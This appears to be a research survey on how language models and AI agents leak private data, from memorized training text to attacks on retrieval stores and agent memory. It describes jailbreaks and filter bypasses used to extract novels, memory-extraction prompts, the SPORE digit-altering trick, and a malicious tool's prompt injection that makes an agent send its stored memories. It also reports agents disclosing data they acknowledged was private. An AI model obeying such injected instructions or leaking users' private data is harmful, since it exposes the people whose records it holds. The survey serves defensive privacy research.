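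The same comparison can set a threshold for the probabilistic test. A training passage counts as evidence of memorization only if its probability is higher than the fifth-highest among the 5,000 later passages, which keeps false positives to about 0.1 percent. After subtracting the false positive rate, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence of memorization for 2.64 percent of passages with 50-token continuations.

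Some of the flawed membership benchmarks also separated their two groups by date. The problem is probably smaller here, because the dates are closer together. Still, if the later articles were harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorization, this method would overstate memorization.

For whole books, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a later book by the same author as the comparison. They found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 tries could extract only 12.3 percent word for word. Some of the memorized text had a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so extracting it at a thousand tries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They therefore propose calling text extractable only if it passes the comparison and an attacker could obtain it in a realistic number of tries.

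### Novels from commercial chatbots

Outsiders often can't run these tests on commercial models. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) notes, for example, that OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 doesn't provide token probabilities. Chatbots also tend to reply to a piece of text instead of continuing it.

Ahmed and colleagues used a different procedure on four commercial models. They supplied the first sentence or two of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

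| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then refused to go past the first chapter, so its low figure may be due as much to refusals as to limited memorization. The settings also differed between models, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking.

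This book was an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books and recovered 10 percent or less of the text in most experiments, although Claude reproduced more than 94 percent of four of the books. They couldn't get any of the models to continue even the opening of *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012. They also failed with their control, a novel published after all four models were trained.

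The experiments took place in August and September 2025, and all four models have since been superseded. The results show that a commercial chatbot could reproduce almost an entire novel at the time. No one seems to have published the same test on newer commercial models, which may leak more or less.

In the closest later study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one open model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on novels, then asked them to expand plot summaries of passages from other novels. For *Gone Girl*, the share of the book that the researchers counted as memorized rose from 6.2 percent to about 35 percent with each model. For some books it reached 85 to 90 percent.

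Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that these percentages are not valid evidence. They count any match of five or more words and combine the matches from 100 outputs per passage, and the plot summaries could have supplied many of the words. In 24 of the 243 results, the study reported 20 to 51 percent coverage even though no output matched its passage for more than 20 words. Liu and colleagues didn't run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much coverage to expect without memorization. Cooper accepts the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, as real extraction. Fine-tuning can therefore bring out memorized text, but the study doesn't reliably show how much.

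### Addresses that a model can guess

Personal data is often much shorter than a passage from a novel. Suppose someone asks the clinic's model for Ruth's email address and it outputs her first name, a dot, her surname and "@gmail.com". The model might have memorized the address or guessed it from her name.

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that guessing explains most of the leakage earlier studies reported. They tested three mGPT models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on text in 32 languages. In one experiment, they gave each model the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in its training data. The largest model completed 1.08 percent of the email addresses and 0.23 percent of the phone numbers.

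For each case, the researchers also measured how much of the answer the prompt already contained. They took the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the answer and divided its length by the length of the answer, with some adjustments for addresses and phone numbers. This overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses that the largest model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. In cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers came after a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. With enough overlap, the models could also complete addresses that were not in their training data.

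These results are good evidence against treating every correct address as memorized. But excluding prompts with a lot of overlap also excludes any memorized address that resembles its owner's name. Luo and colleagues tested fairly small models and did not study fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to much larger models or to the clinic's model.

### Enron addresses after training on harmless facts

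Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tried to rule out this kind of guessing. They used emails from the American company Enron, which a federal regulator had made public during an investigation. They discarded email addresses that followed common patterns, such as a first name and surname separated by a dot, and chose 200 of the rest. As a control, they invented 100 employees and an address for each.

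The researchers then trained three models with reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training data consisted of 1,052 factual questions and contained no email addresses. Before and after this training, they asked each model for the 200 addresses, giving the person's name and allowing ten attempts per question. They also asked each model to list any Enron addresses it could.

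| Model | Share of the 200 addresses recalled, before | After | Real addresses listed without being given a name, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37% | 50 | 83 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 74 addresses, up from 31. The researchers report that none of the invented addresses were recovered. DeepSeek's refusal rate stayed at 8.78 percent, so a safety check that only counted refusals would have missed the change.

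Zhang and Mireshghallah argue that the open-ended request overcomes Luo and colleagues' objection because it gives the model no name to build an address from. But the model could have memorized an employee's name and worked out the address from that. The researchers checked the listed addresses against the whole collection, including addresses that follow common patterns.

The invented addresses are also a weaker control than they seem. Each combined a few letters with a two-digit number, which a model would be very unlikely to guess. The real addresses may have followed patterns that the researchers didn't filter out, and training could have made the models better at guessing addresses of that kind. Real Enron addresses missing from the models' training data would be a better control, though it would be hard to show that any were missing.

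The published results also come from the point in training when recall was highest, which makes the increase look somewhat larger. The training may also have been more closely related to recalling email addresses than it sounds, since one sample question asks for a named person's birthday, which is a similar kind of recall. Even so, guessing seems unlikely to explain the whole increase in DeepSeek.

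The two studies are also more compatible than they first appear. Qwen3-8B is the closest in size to the models that Luo and colleagues tested, and before the extra training it recalled only one of the 200 addresses.

### From famous books to one visit note

Novels and Enron addresses are unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized. The Enron emails have been public for years, and an employee's address can appear in the headers of many messages. Ruth's note, by contrast, was in only one private fine-tuning set.

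Models memorize little of many texts they train on, even public ones. In the experiments by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had trained on the novel *Killer Instinct* but showed almost no sign of having memorized it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of the sequences they train on. The paper lists duplication as one factor that makes memorization more likely.

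Fine-tuning on a small dataset is a closer comparison for Ruth's note. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted random codes in fine-tuning data at OpenAI. They then measured exposure, which depends on how highly the model ranks the true code among other candidates:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true code)

One experiment fine-tuned a model that reads both text and images, then ranked each code among 20,000 candidates. Codes that appeared once in training had a median exposure of 4.11, a rank of about 1,160. When the training set also contained other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times, that median rose to 6.99, a rank of about 157. Under those conditions, codes that appeared twice typically ranked first.

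A single appearance can therefore leave a measurable trace, although a code ranked 157th is unlikely to appear in an ordinary answer. This is reassuring for a random account number, but Ruth's diagnosis may be less safe because an attacker could have only a few plausible illnesses to choose between. If the attacker can see token probabilities, even a small increase for "epilepsy" might be useful, though they would still have to show that it came from Ruth's note and not from general patterns the model learned about similar patients.

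Exposure also depends on when the examples appear in training. With a constant learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), codes that appeared eight times near the end of training had much higher exposure than those that appeared eight times near the beginning. When the learning rate fell during training, the pattern reversed. An audit that plants its records at only one point in training could therefore miss a leak.

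### What differential privacy costs

Training with differential privacy has the strongest measured effect among these defenses. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha and colleagues ran the standard test on about a million training passages and found no exact matches or near matches (within an edit distance of 10 percent), so the true rate on this test is probably below about three in a million. Every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy had some detectable memorization. But the test checks only one continuation per passage, so it could miss text that the model would reproduce occasionally.

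VaultGemma's privacy protection came with a large loss of factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, VaultGemma scored 11.24, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.75. Sinha and colleagues say VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that privately trained models make more false statements. They had models write encyclopedia articles, then used software to split each article into claims and check them against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 percent of claims from the privately trained VaultGemma were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL, whose training data predates the Wikipedia articles used in the test, scored 39.1 percent.

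Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because Google also changed its model design and training methods between Gemma versions. The fine-tuning experiments are a fairer test, since every version started from the same model, GPT-J 6B. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles and tested it on recent AI topics:

| Version of GPT-J 6B | Correct claims |
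|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% |

With the stricter guarantee, the model did no better than it had without fine-tuning. Human reviewers found more unsupported claims in articles from the ε = 16 model than in those from the ordinary one.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared only once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

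A clinic that trains its model with differential privacy would have the same difficulty. The noise that hides Ruth's diagnosis would also hide a dangerous drug reaction described in only a few notes. A doctor who asks the model about the drug might then get a made-up answer.

### Removing copies and masking secrets

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it reduced memorization, and their own results show why it should help. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite emails, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 4, which corresponds to a rank of about 625 out of 10,000. Codes that appeared 16 times typically ranked first, and the model often wrote them out exactly.

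But deduplication doesn't protect a note that appears only once. It can also miss a fact that is repeated in different words. If 20 of Ruth's notes mention her epilepsy in different ways, a program that looks for repeated passages may keep all of them.

Masking, which replaces private details with a placeholder, can make memorization worse if it covers only part of a training example. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes its model to turn visit notes into letters, using notes as inputs and finished letters as targets. If the clinic masks "epilepsy" in the note but not in the letter, the model can't copy the word. To write the letter correctly, it has to associate the diagnosis with other details, such as Ruth's name.

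Schwarzschild and colleagues compared these arrangements using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. When a code was masked in the input but not in the target, its median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. When the code was visible in both, its median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code from the input. The clinic should therefore mask the diagnosis in both the note and the letter, and remove details that would reveal it indirectly.

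Leaving everything visible is not safe either. The experiments trained the model to predict only the target text, but some fine-tuning also trains it to predict the input.

### Refusals, output filters and unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the memorized text may remain in its weights. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later agreed to an identical one. Cooper describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's service and recovered parts of *New York Times* articles. Refusals may therefore protect Ruth from a casual question but not from someone who can fine-tune the model or keep trying.

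Output filters can fail too. Gemini's interface sometimes stopped returning text and referred the researchers to a policy on reciting copyrighted material, but they avoided these blocks by changing their requests and settings.

Filters that look only for exact copies also miss near-copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found passages that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but more than an 85 percent chance of reproducing with small changes. A filter would also have to catch paraphrases such as "she has had seizures since childhood", which reveals much the same thing as Ruth's original note. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can work out what a filter protects by seeing what it blocks.

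Unlearning changes a trained model's weights to remove the influence of particular data. None of these experiments measured how well it works, but they suggest how to test it. Luo and colleagues point out that some methods edit a model to remove addresses it has revealed without checking whether it had memorized them. If the clinic's model guessed Ruth's address from her name, removing a memory of the address wouldn't stop it from guessing again. For memorized data, the clinic would also need to repeat the test after any further training, because Zhang and Mireshghallah's models revealed more addresses after training on questions that didn't mention those addresses.

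## Attack experiments on retrieval stores and agent memory

Ruth Hale's current record is an easier target than her old visit note because the database stores the record word for word. An attacker who can trigger the right search doesn't need the model to have memorized anything.

Lahjouji and Colaco describe three ways a document store can leak. The model can repeat passages that a search found. Someone can turn the store's embeddings back into text. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning, and search software finds passages whose embeddings are close to the question's.) Search scores can also reveal whether a particular document is in the store.

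In most published experiments, the attacker's questions can retrieve any record in the store. That is realistic for a company's public help pages, but for patient charts it would mean that the clinic had no access control. These experiments therefore mostly measure how much a store leaks without access control.

### Making a store repeat its records

According to *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), an extraction query has to get the search to return documents the attacker hasn't seen yet and get the model to reproduce them. Attackers often add a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past the model's refusals.

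Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six attacks, each with 200 queries. They built stores from patients' conversations with doctors, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon descriptions. The answering models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows the percentage of retrieved passages that were distinct, averaged over the four stores. The last column gives the results when the software discarded passages that weren't similar enough to the query.

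| How the attack writes its queries | No defense | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model write random sentences | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| Strings random tokens together | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| Asks ordinary questions about topics that have worked before | 24.5 | 31.3 |
| Alternates new topics with text that continues extracted passages | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| Picks tokens to match the embedding of random outside text | 56.9 | 28.7 |
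| Picks tokens to land far from everything already extracted | 60.9 | 24.0 |

A score of 60.9 means that about 61 of every 100 returned passages were distinct, not that the attacker extracted 61% of the store. The defense also reduces the total number of passages returned, so the score for ordinary questions can rise even if the attacker gets fewer records.

The highest-scoring attack worked well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the store. Attacks written in natural language did about as well with a different embedding model as with the same one. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, note that existing attacks often extract little data, and propose choosing better queries by estimating which topics a store covers.

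The way the clinic stores its records also affects how well the attacks work. When Qi and colleagues converted records into short statements linking two things, such as "Ruth Hale, has, epilepsy", the attacks recovered more private information per token than from full records. Cutting the text into fixed-length pieces made extraction harder.

The attacker in this benchmark could query the whole store, and none of the four defenses checked permissions. In a clinic, the results are relevant to a receptionist who is allowed to open every chart, or to a stranger if there are no access rules. They don't apply to a patient whose searches reach only their own record.

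### Testing whether a record is in the store

Membership inference also works on document stores. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a system tends to answer questions about a document more accurately and consistently when the document is in its store. An attacker can measure this difference without seeing the search results.

*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker asks ordinary questions that the system can answer only if it has the target document. Suppose Ruth's employer has a copy of a letter from her neurologist and wants to know whether the clinic's system has it too. The employer could ask the system questions such as which drug she changed in March and what dose she started on, then check the answers against the letter.

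The attack took 30 questions and cost less than two cents per document. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it found about twice as many members as earlier attacks. Simple detectors flagged the earlier attacks' prompts up to 76 times more often than its own, because the earlier prompts used jailbreaks or odd wording.

Testing 10,000 letters this way would cost under $200, but it would take 300,000 questions, which the clinic could notice or limit. Testing one letter would be much harder to spot. Permission filtering stops both kinds of test if the employer isn't allowed to read Ruth's record.

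### Turning embeddings back into text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that an attacker can recover text from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in a search index. Their software guesses a text, computes its embedding, compares it with the stolen one, and revises the guess until the two are close. It recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages exactly, as well as full names from clinical notes. Exact recovery is harder for a typical visit note, which is longer than 32 tokens, but partial recovery can still expose a name or diagnosis because these take only a few words. A search index therefore needs as much protection as the documents it covers.

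An attacker with a copy of the embeddings and access to the model that produced them can carry out this attack without querying the assistant. The likely attackers are therefore an intruder or the company that hosts the index. Permission filtering doesn't prevent this attack, because it only controls searches that go through the clinic's software.

Dividing the index by user may not help either. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mem0, a widely used memory service, keeps all users' memories in the same physical storage and separates them with filters on user identifiers. A thief who copied that storage would get every user's memories.

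The appropriate protection is to hide the index from its host. Lin and colleagues describe one system that compares embeddings while still encrypted and another that keeps an agent's memory in secure hardware and disguises which entries the software reads. Neither system controls what the model does with a passage after decryption.

### Extracting records from a shared memory

Many agents search their memory much as they would a document store, retrieving the notes most similar to each new request.

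*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents MEXTRA, an attack that uses ordinary prompts to extract the notes in an agent's memory. One part of each prompt specifies which content the attacker wants, and another specifies how the agent should output it. *CIPL* (Huang, Hou and Meng, 2026) explains why both parts are necessary. A request for "all previous content" often fails because the model attends to its other instructions instead of the retrieved notes. The requested output also has to suit the way the agent acts. A shopping agent that types into a search box might reveal the notes there, even if it never writes a normal reply.

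With 30 prompts, Wang and colleagues recovered 50 of 200 stored requests from an agent that answers questions about medical records, and 26 of 200 from a shopping agent. The number of requests each agent retrieved per prompt limited these totals. The medical agent retrieved four, so 30 prompts could have revealed at most 120. Both agents stored all users' requests together, without separating them by user or session, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If each user had a separate memory, the same prompts would return only the attacker's own requests.

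An attack called SPORE, published in April 2026, starts when the secret is already in the model's context. A model that refuses to reveal an account number may still give a slightly altered version. For example, the attacker might get the model to add two to one randomly chosen digit of a nine-digit number. The attacker doesn't know which digit changed but has only nine possibilities to try.

*SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 560 cases involving data such as bank account numbers, phone numbers and addresses. An attempt succeeded if the correct value was among at most 20 candidates. The table gives the percentage of secrets recovered.

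| Model | SPORE, one attempt | SPORE, up to five attempts | MEXTRA-style prompts, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.5 | 93.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.5 | 89.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.0 | 62.9 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.0 | 49.1 | 1.1 |

An attacker still has to find the right candidate, which took 5.45 tries on average. Testing that many is practical for a password on a site that allows repeated attempts, but harder for an address. Five attempts could also produce up to 100 candidates.

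These experiments test only whether a model will protect information already in its context. They don't examine how another person's account number got into a context that the attacker can query, which a working access check should prevent. The results are still a good reason not to rely on the model to refuse when that check fails.

### When every user has a separate memory

Gao and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account, so a stranger can't extract it by writing prompts from another account. Their attack, also called SPORE but unrelated to the April one, gets around this separation with a malicious tool.

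Suppose Ruth has a personal assistant with its own memory, and she connects it to a weather service that an attacker controls. The attack would work like this:

1. Ruth asks about the weather, and the service's reply contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to send back whatever it remembers.
2. The next reply contains only a topic, such as "medication". The agent automatically searches its memory for related notes and includes them in its next call to the service.
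3. The service reads those notes and chooses a new topic, aiming for parts of the memory it hasn't reached.
4. Before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, the service leaves an instruction that restarts the process during a later request.

Sending the instruction and the topics separately makes the search more precise. When earlier attacks put both in the same message, the instruction affected the embedding, so different topics kept returning the same notes.

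Gao and colleagues filled an agent's memory with 200 records based on patients' conversations with doctors. The results in the table are for an agent that used GPT-5-mini.

| Use of the malicious tool | Share of the 200 records recovered |
|---|---|
| 200 requests that use the tool | 80.0% |
| 20 requests that use it, each followed by other questions in the same session | 47.0% |
| One request that uses it, followed by other questions in the same session | 14.0% |
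| One request that uses it, then 200 routine questions in later sessions | 76.5% |

The last result is the most worrying because the user called the tool only once. But the later questions were closely related to the saved instruction, so the agent was likely to retrieve it. With less related questions, the attack recovered 42 percent. It also recovered 29.5 to 67.5 percent of the records on two commercial agent platforms, Dify and Coze, in experiments that used test data and Mem0's memory.

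A user might notice the attack. In the first experiment, the agent gave a correct answer to only 61.5 percent of the requests.

The weakness in these experiments was that the agent could search all of its own user's memory while dealing with any tool. The attacker never gained access to another user's memory. Gao and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, sorting memories by sensitivity and limiting which ones each tool may receive. The weather service could then get Ruth's city but not her medication. This is close to the label checks in information-flow control. They did test two other defenses. A warning in the agent's instructions reduced the recovered share from 80 to 32.5 percent, and a second model that filtered the tool's replies reduced it to 54 percent.

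### How summaries change the leak

Many agents save summaries instead of full conversations. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects leakage. They hid made-up codes in 500 chat histories, then tried to extract them with direct questions, indirect questions and jailbreaks. They also measured how often the agent correctly answered ordinary questions that depended on the history.

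| What the memory stores | Gemma 3 12B: ordinary questions answered | Codes extracted | GPT-4o mini: ordinary questions answered | Codes extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| One sentence per session | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

When the memory stored full messages, retrieving more of them helped both the user and the attacker. With six pieces of history retrieved instead of one, Gemma's score on ordinary questions rose from 46 to 66 percent, and extraction rose from 47 to about 90 percent. When the memory stored summaries, retrieving more made no difference to extraction, because most summaries didn't contain the code.

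The roughly 60 percent drop in extraction probably overstates the benefit for someone like Ruth. A summary of key facts is likely to omit a random code that came up once. It is much more likely to mention her epilepsy, because it affects the help she needs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their codes are unlike the facts people usually want deleted.

In the experiments, the attacker could also question an agent already connected to the victim's memory. This is realistic if someone picks up the victim's unlocked phone, but otherwise an access check should stop a stranger from reaching that agent.

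### Whether "forget me" removes the copies

One user's memory can contain several copies of the same fact, so dividing memory by user doesn't solve the problem of deletion. When Chen and colleagues deleted only the original messages from 50 histories, the key-fact summaries still revealed the code in 21 percent of cases with Gemma and 22 percent with GPT-4o mini.

Deleting the original had no measurable effect on the summaries, which had revealed the code in 21 and 20 percent of cases before any deletion. Deletion appeared to work about four times out of five, mostly because those summaries had never included the code. Rewriting the affected summaries from cleaned text, deleting the code from every copy, and replacing it with a redaction mark each reduced recovery to zero.

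Lin and colleagues report similar results from AfterDeleteBench, which used 200 pairs of made-up profiles. After the software deleted only the source record, the fact could still be reconstructed in 73.5 percent of cases. A filter that blocked new memories containing the exact fact stopped the agent from saving it again but didn't change the reconstruction rate. Deleting or rebuilding everything derived from the source brought the rate to zero, which worked because the system had a complete record of which memories came from which.

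Lin and colleagues studied the side effects of such thorough deletion. They built 24 pairs of memories with A-MEM, a system that links related notes, and added five unrelated entries after each deletion. They then searched for a marker from the deleted record and checked whether unrelated information had survived.

| Deletion method | Marker still present | Unrelated information recovered |
|---|---|---|
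| Delete only the source record | 1 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Delete the source and everything linked to it | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Rebuild the memory without the source | 0 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Deleting everything linked to the source removed all five original records in each memory. If Ruth asked her assistant to delete what it had stored about her epilepsy, it could also delete her address and her preference for morning appointments. How much is lost depends on how densely the system links its notes. Across eight other memories, the linked set ranged from 5 of 96 records to the entire store.

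Rebuilding the memory preserved much more, but it requires the remaining source material and a reliable history of how the system used it. When Lin and colleagues removed half of that history in continuous blocks, a search for derived records missed 79 percent of them, compared with 36.9 percent when the same amount was removed at random. Deletion would fail to reach the missed records, though some of them might not reveal the fact.

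### Measured defenses and what they cost

None of these studies measured permission filtering, although it would block most of their attacks by strangers. The reason to expect this is the noninterference property of filtered search, which requires correct permissions on every record, including summaries. Lin and colleagues describe a memory system that lets users read a summary only if they can read all its sources, the same rule that labels follow in information-flow control.

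People with broad access need other limits. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a model that screened each query for signs of extraction blocked most attacks but failed against the one that uses ordinary questions. That attack copied very little text, with a word-overlap score of about 2 out of 100 on a Vietnamese medical dataset, compared with 99 for the attack that targets unexplored parts of the store. But a paraphrase of Ruth's diagnosis reveals as much as a quotation. The screening model also judged each query separately, so the test doesn't show whether a clinic could catch a receptionist by reviewing a whole day's questions together.

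On the same Vietnamese data, telling the model to summarize reduced copying, cutting the random-token attack's overlap score from 100 to about 4. Requiring a very high similarity between query and passage stopped almost every attack from retrieving anything, but it also caused ordinary searches to miss many relevant records.

Another approach is to change what the model receives. Lin and colleagues tested this on 287 pairs of cases in which an agent could reveal a sensitive fact by combining several memories. Masking private values reduced disclosure from 13.9 percent to zero, but task completion fell from 20.2 to 5.2 percent. Removing only the details that linked the memories reduced disclosure to 5.6 percent and left task completion at 19.2 percent, but refusals roughly doubled.

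The clinic could also build its index from synthetic documents, but Lin and colleagues note that a trusted program must still read the originals and that someone must check whether the synthetic text identifies real people.

For differential privacy, the best measured trade-off comes from DP-MemView, the system that chooses from a public list of instructions instead of showing memories to the model. Its developers compared three ways of using a synthetic user's memory over 16 fixed queries with Qwen2.5-7B. An auditor tried to tell from the replies whether the memory contained a protected attribute. The auditor's success was measured by AUC, where 0.5 is equal to guessing.

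| Method | Auditor's AUC | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Release only what the task needs | 0.832 | 0.524 |
| Replace private values with typed placeholders | 0.500 | 0.386 |
| DP-MemView with a budget of 2 per attribute | 0.490 | 0.506 |

DP-MemView reduced the auditor to guessing and lost about 3 percent of the usefulness score, while using placeholders lost about 26 percent. A stronger auditor might do better, since a privacy budget of 2 permits some leakage. The loss was small partly because general advice can often replace a private detail in a recommendation. More usefulness is lost when the answer has to come from the documents themselves, which is why the private voting methods needed an ε of about 10 to be useful.

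## Tests of agents doing ordinary tasks with no attacker

An assistant can leak Ruth Hale's diagnosis while doing what the receptionist asked, even when nobody is trying to steal it. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving agents routine tasks in invented workplaces.

### How the tests work

The researchers make up a person and a set of private records, then give the agent a task, such as booking a follow-up. They also list the fields the task requires. They record what the agent writes in each channel and check it for private fields that aren't on the list.

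In AgentLeak, a benchmark by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a typical scenario has 29 private fields, and the task requires three of them. Two experts, such as healthcare compliance officers, rated every field, and a field counted as required only if both thought the task definitely or probably required it. To find leaks, software searches for planted marker strings and standard formats such as Social Security numbers, then a language model checks for paraphrases. Paraphrases made up 82 percent of the leaks, so a filter that looks only for exact strings would miss most of them.

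A run counts as leaking if the agent discloses even one field. A phone number therefore counts as much as a full psychiatric history, so the leak rate is a poor measure of harm.

Earlier tests were less demanding. In ConfAIde, which Mireshghallah helped build, a model writing to-do items after a meeting might remind Alice to attend her own surprise party. GPT-3.5 revealed secrets 95 percent of the time and GPT-4 22 percent. In half of the failures, the model acknowledged that the information was private and disclosed it anyway.

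A later benchmark, PrivacyLens, has the model take an action such as sending a message. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) points out that PrivacyLens supplies all the context in advance and judges only one final action. But tests with PrivacyLens found that a model's answers to questions about privacy poorly predict what it does when it acts, and *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as a reason to test complete agents.

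### Answers, messages and shared memory

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This gave 4,979 usable runs. Each run included one version with a single agent and another in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent. Half of the scenarios contained an attack, but the attacks made little difference to these rates:

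| Where private data appeared | All runs | Runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% | 26.6% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% | 46.4% |

Dividing the work among agents seemed to make final answers safer than those of single agents, which leaked private information in 43.2 percent of their final answers. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the coordinator also received more structured instructions, which could explain some of the difference.

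In 41.7 percent of runs, the final answer was clean but a message or memory entry contained private data. The paper describes this as output checks missing 41.7 percent of violations, but the percentage is of all runs. Among runs that leaked anywhere, the figure is about 60 percent. In healthcare, messages between agents leaked private data in 87.1 percent of runs.

These rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in only 28 to 35 percent of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to attacks in the main experiment, but in that experiment the runs without attacks leaked as often as the runs with them. In another attack-free set, which they chose for its demanding disclosure decisions, the order was reversed, with answers leaking in 48 percent of runs and internal channels in 31 percent. The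 experiments are good evidence that agents often pass each other data they don't need, but they don't establish a typical rate.

### When the message stays inside the clinic

Huang and colleagues' definition would count the messages between the clinic's agents as exposures, not leaks, if no outsider reads them. Similarly, a receptionist who hands a colleague a patient's whole chart instead of one page hasn't told anyone outside the clinic about the patient's epilepsy.

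El Yagoubi and colleagues accept much of this objection. They distinguish policy breaches, increased risk, and actual breaches of confidentiality, and say their benchmark mainly measures policy breaches. They base their reply on data minimization, the principle that an organization should use and share only the data it needs. European data protection law and US health privacy rules both contain versions of this principle, which also applies to sharing within an organization.

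That is a reason to measure internal messages, but not to add them to the count of disclosures as if the two were equally serious. If another company runs the second agent, the message has left the clinic and the objection no longer applies. Agents put unneeded private data into calls to outside tools in 62 to 86 percent of scenarios, in a sample of 100 per model. For Ruth, an unnecessary detail is more worrying when it goes to the calendar company than when it passes between the clinic's own programs.

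### Results for models from 2026

The models in *AgentLeak* are now old. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models released between February and September 2026. It counted a leak only when protected data reached a person outside the permitted group, which avoids the dispute over internal messages. In one example, an agent running GPT-6 Astra had to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate, and included details from a background check.

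The study combined the models with four agent frameworks, which run a model in a loop and connect it to tools. It used 936 tasks and repeated each five times. The table shows nine of the 12 combinations.

| Model | Framework | Tasks completed | Leaked on first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
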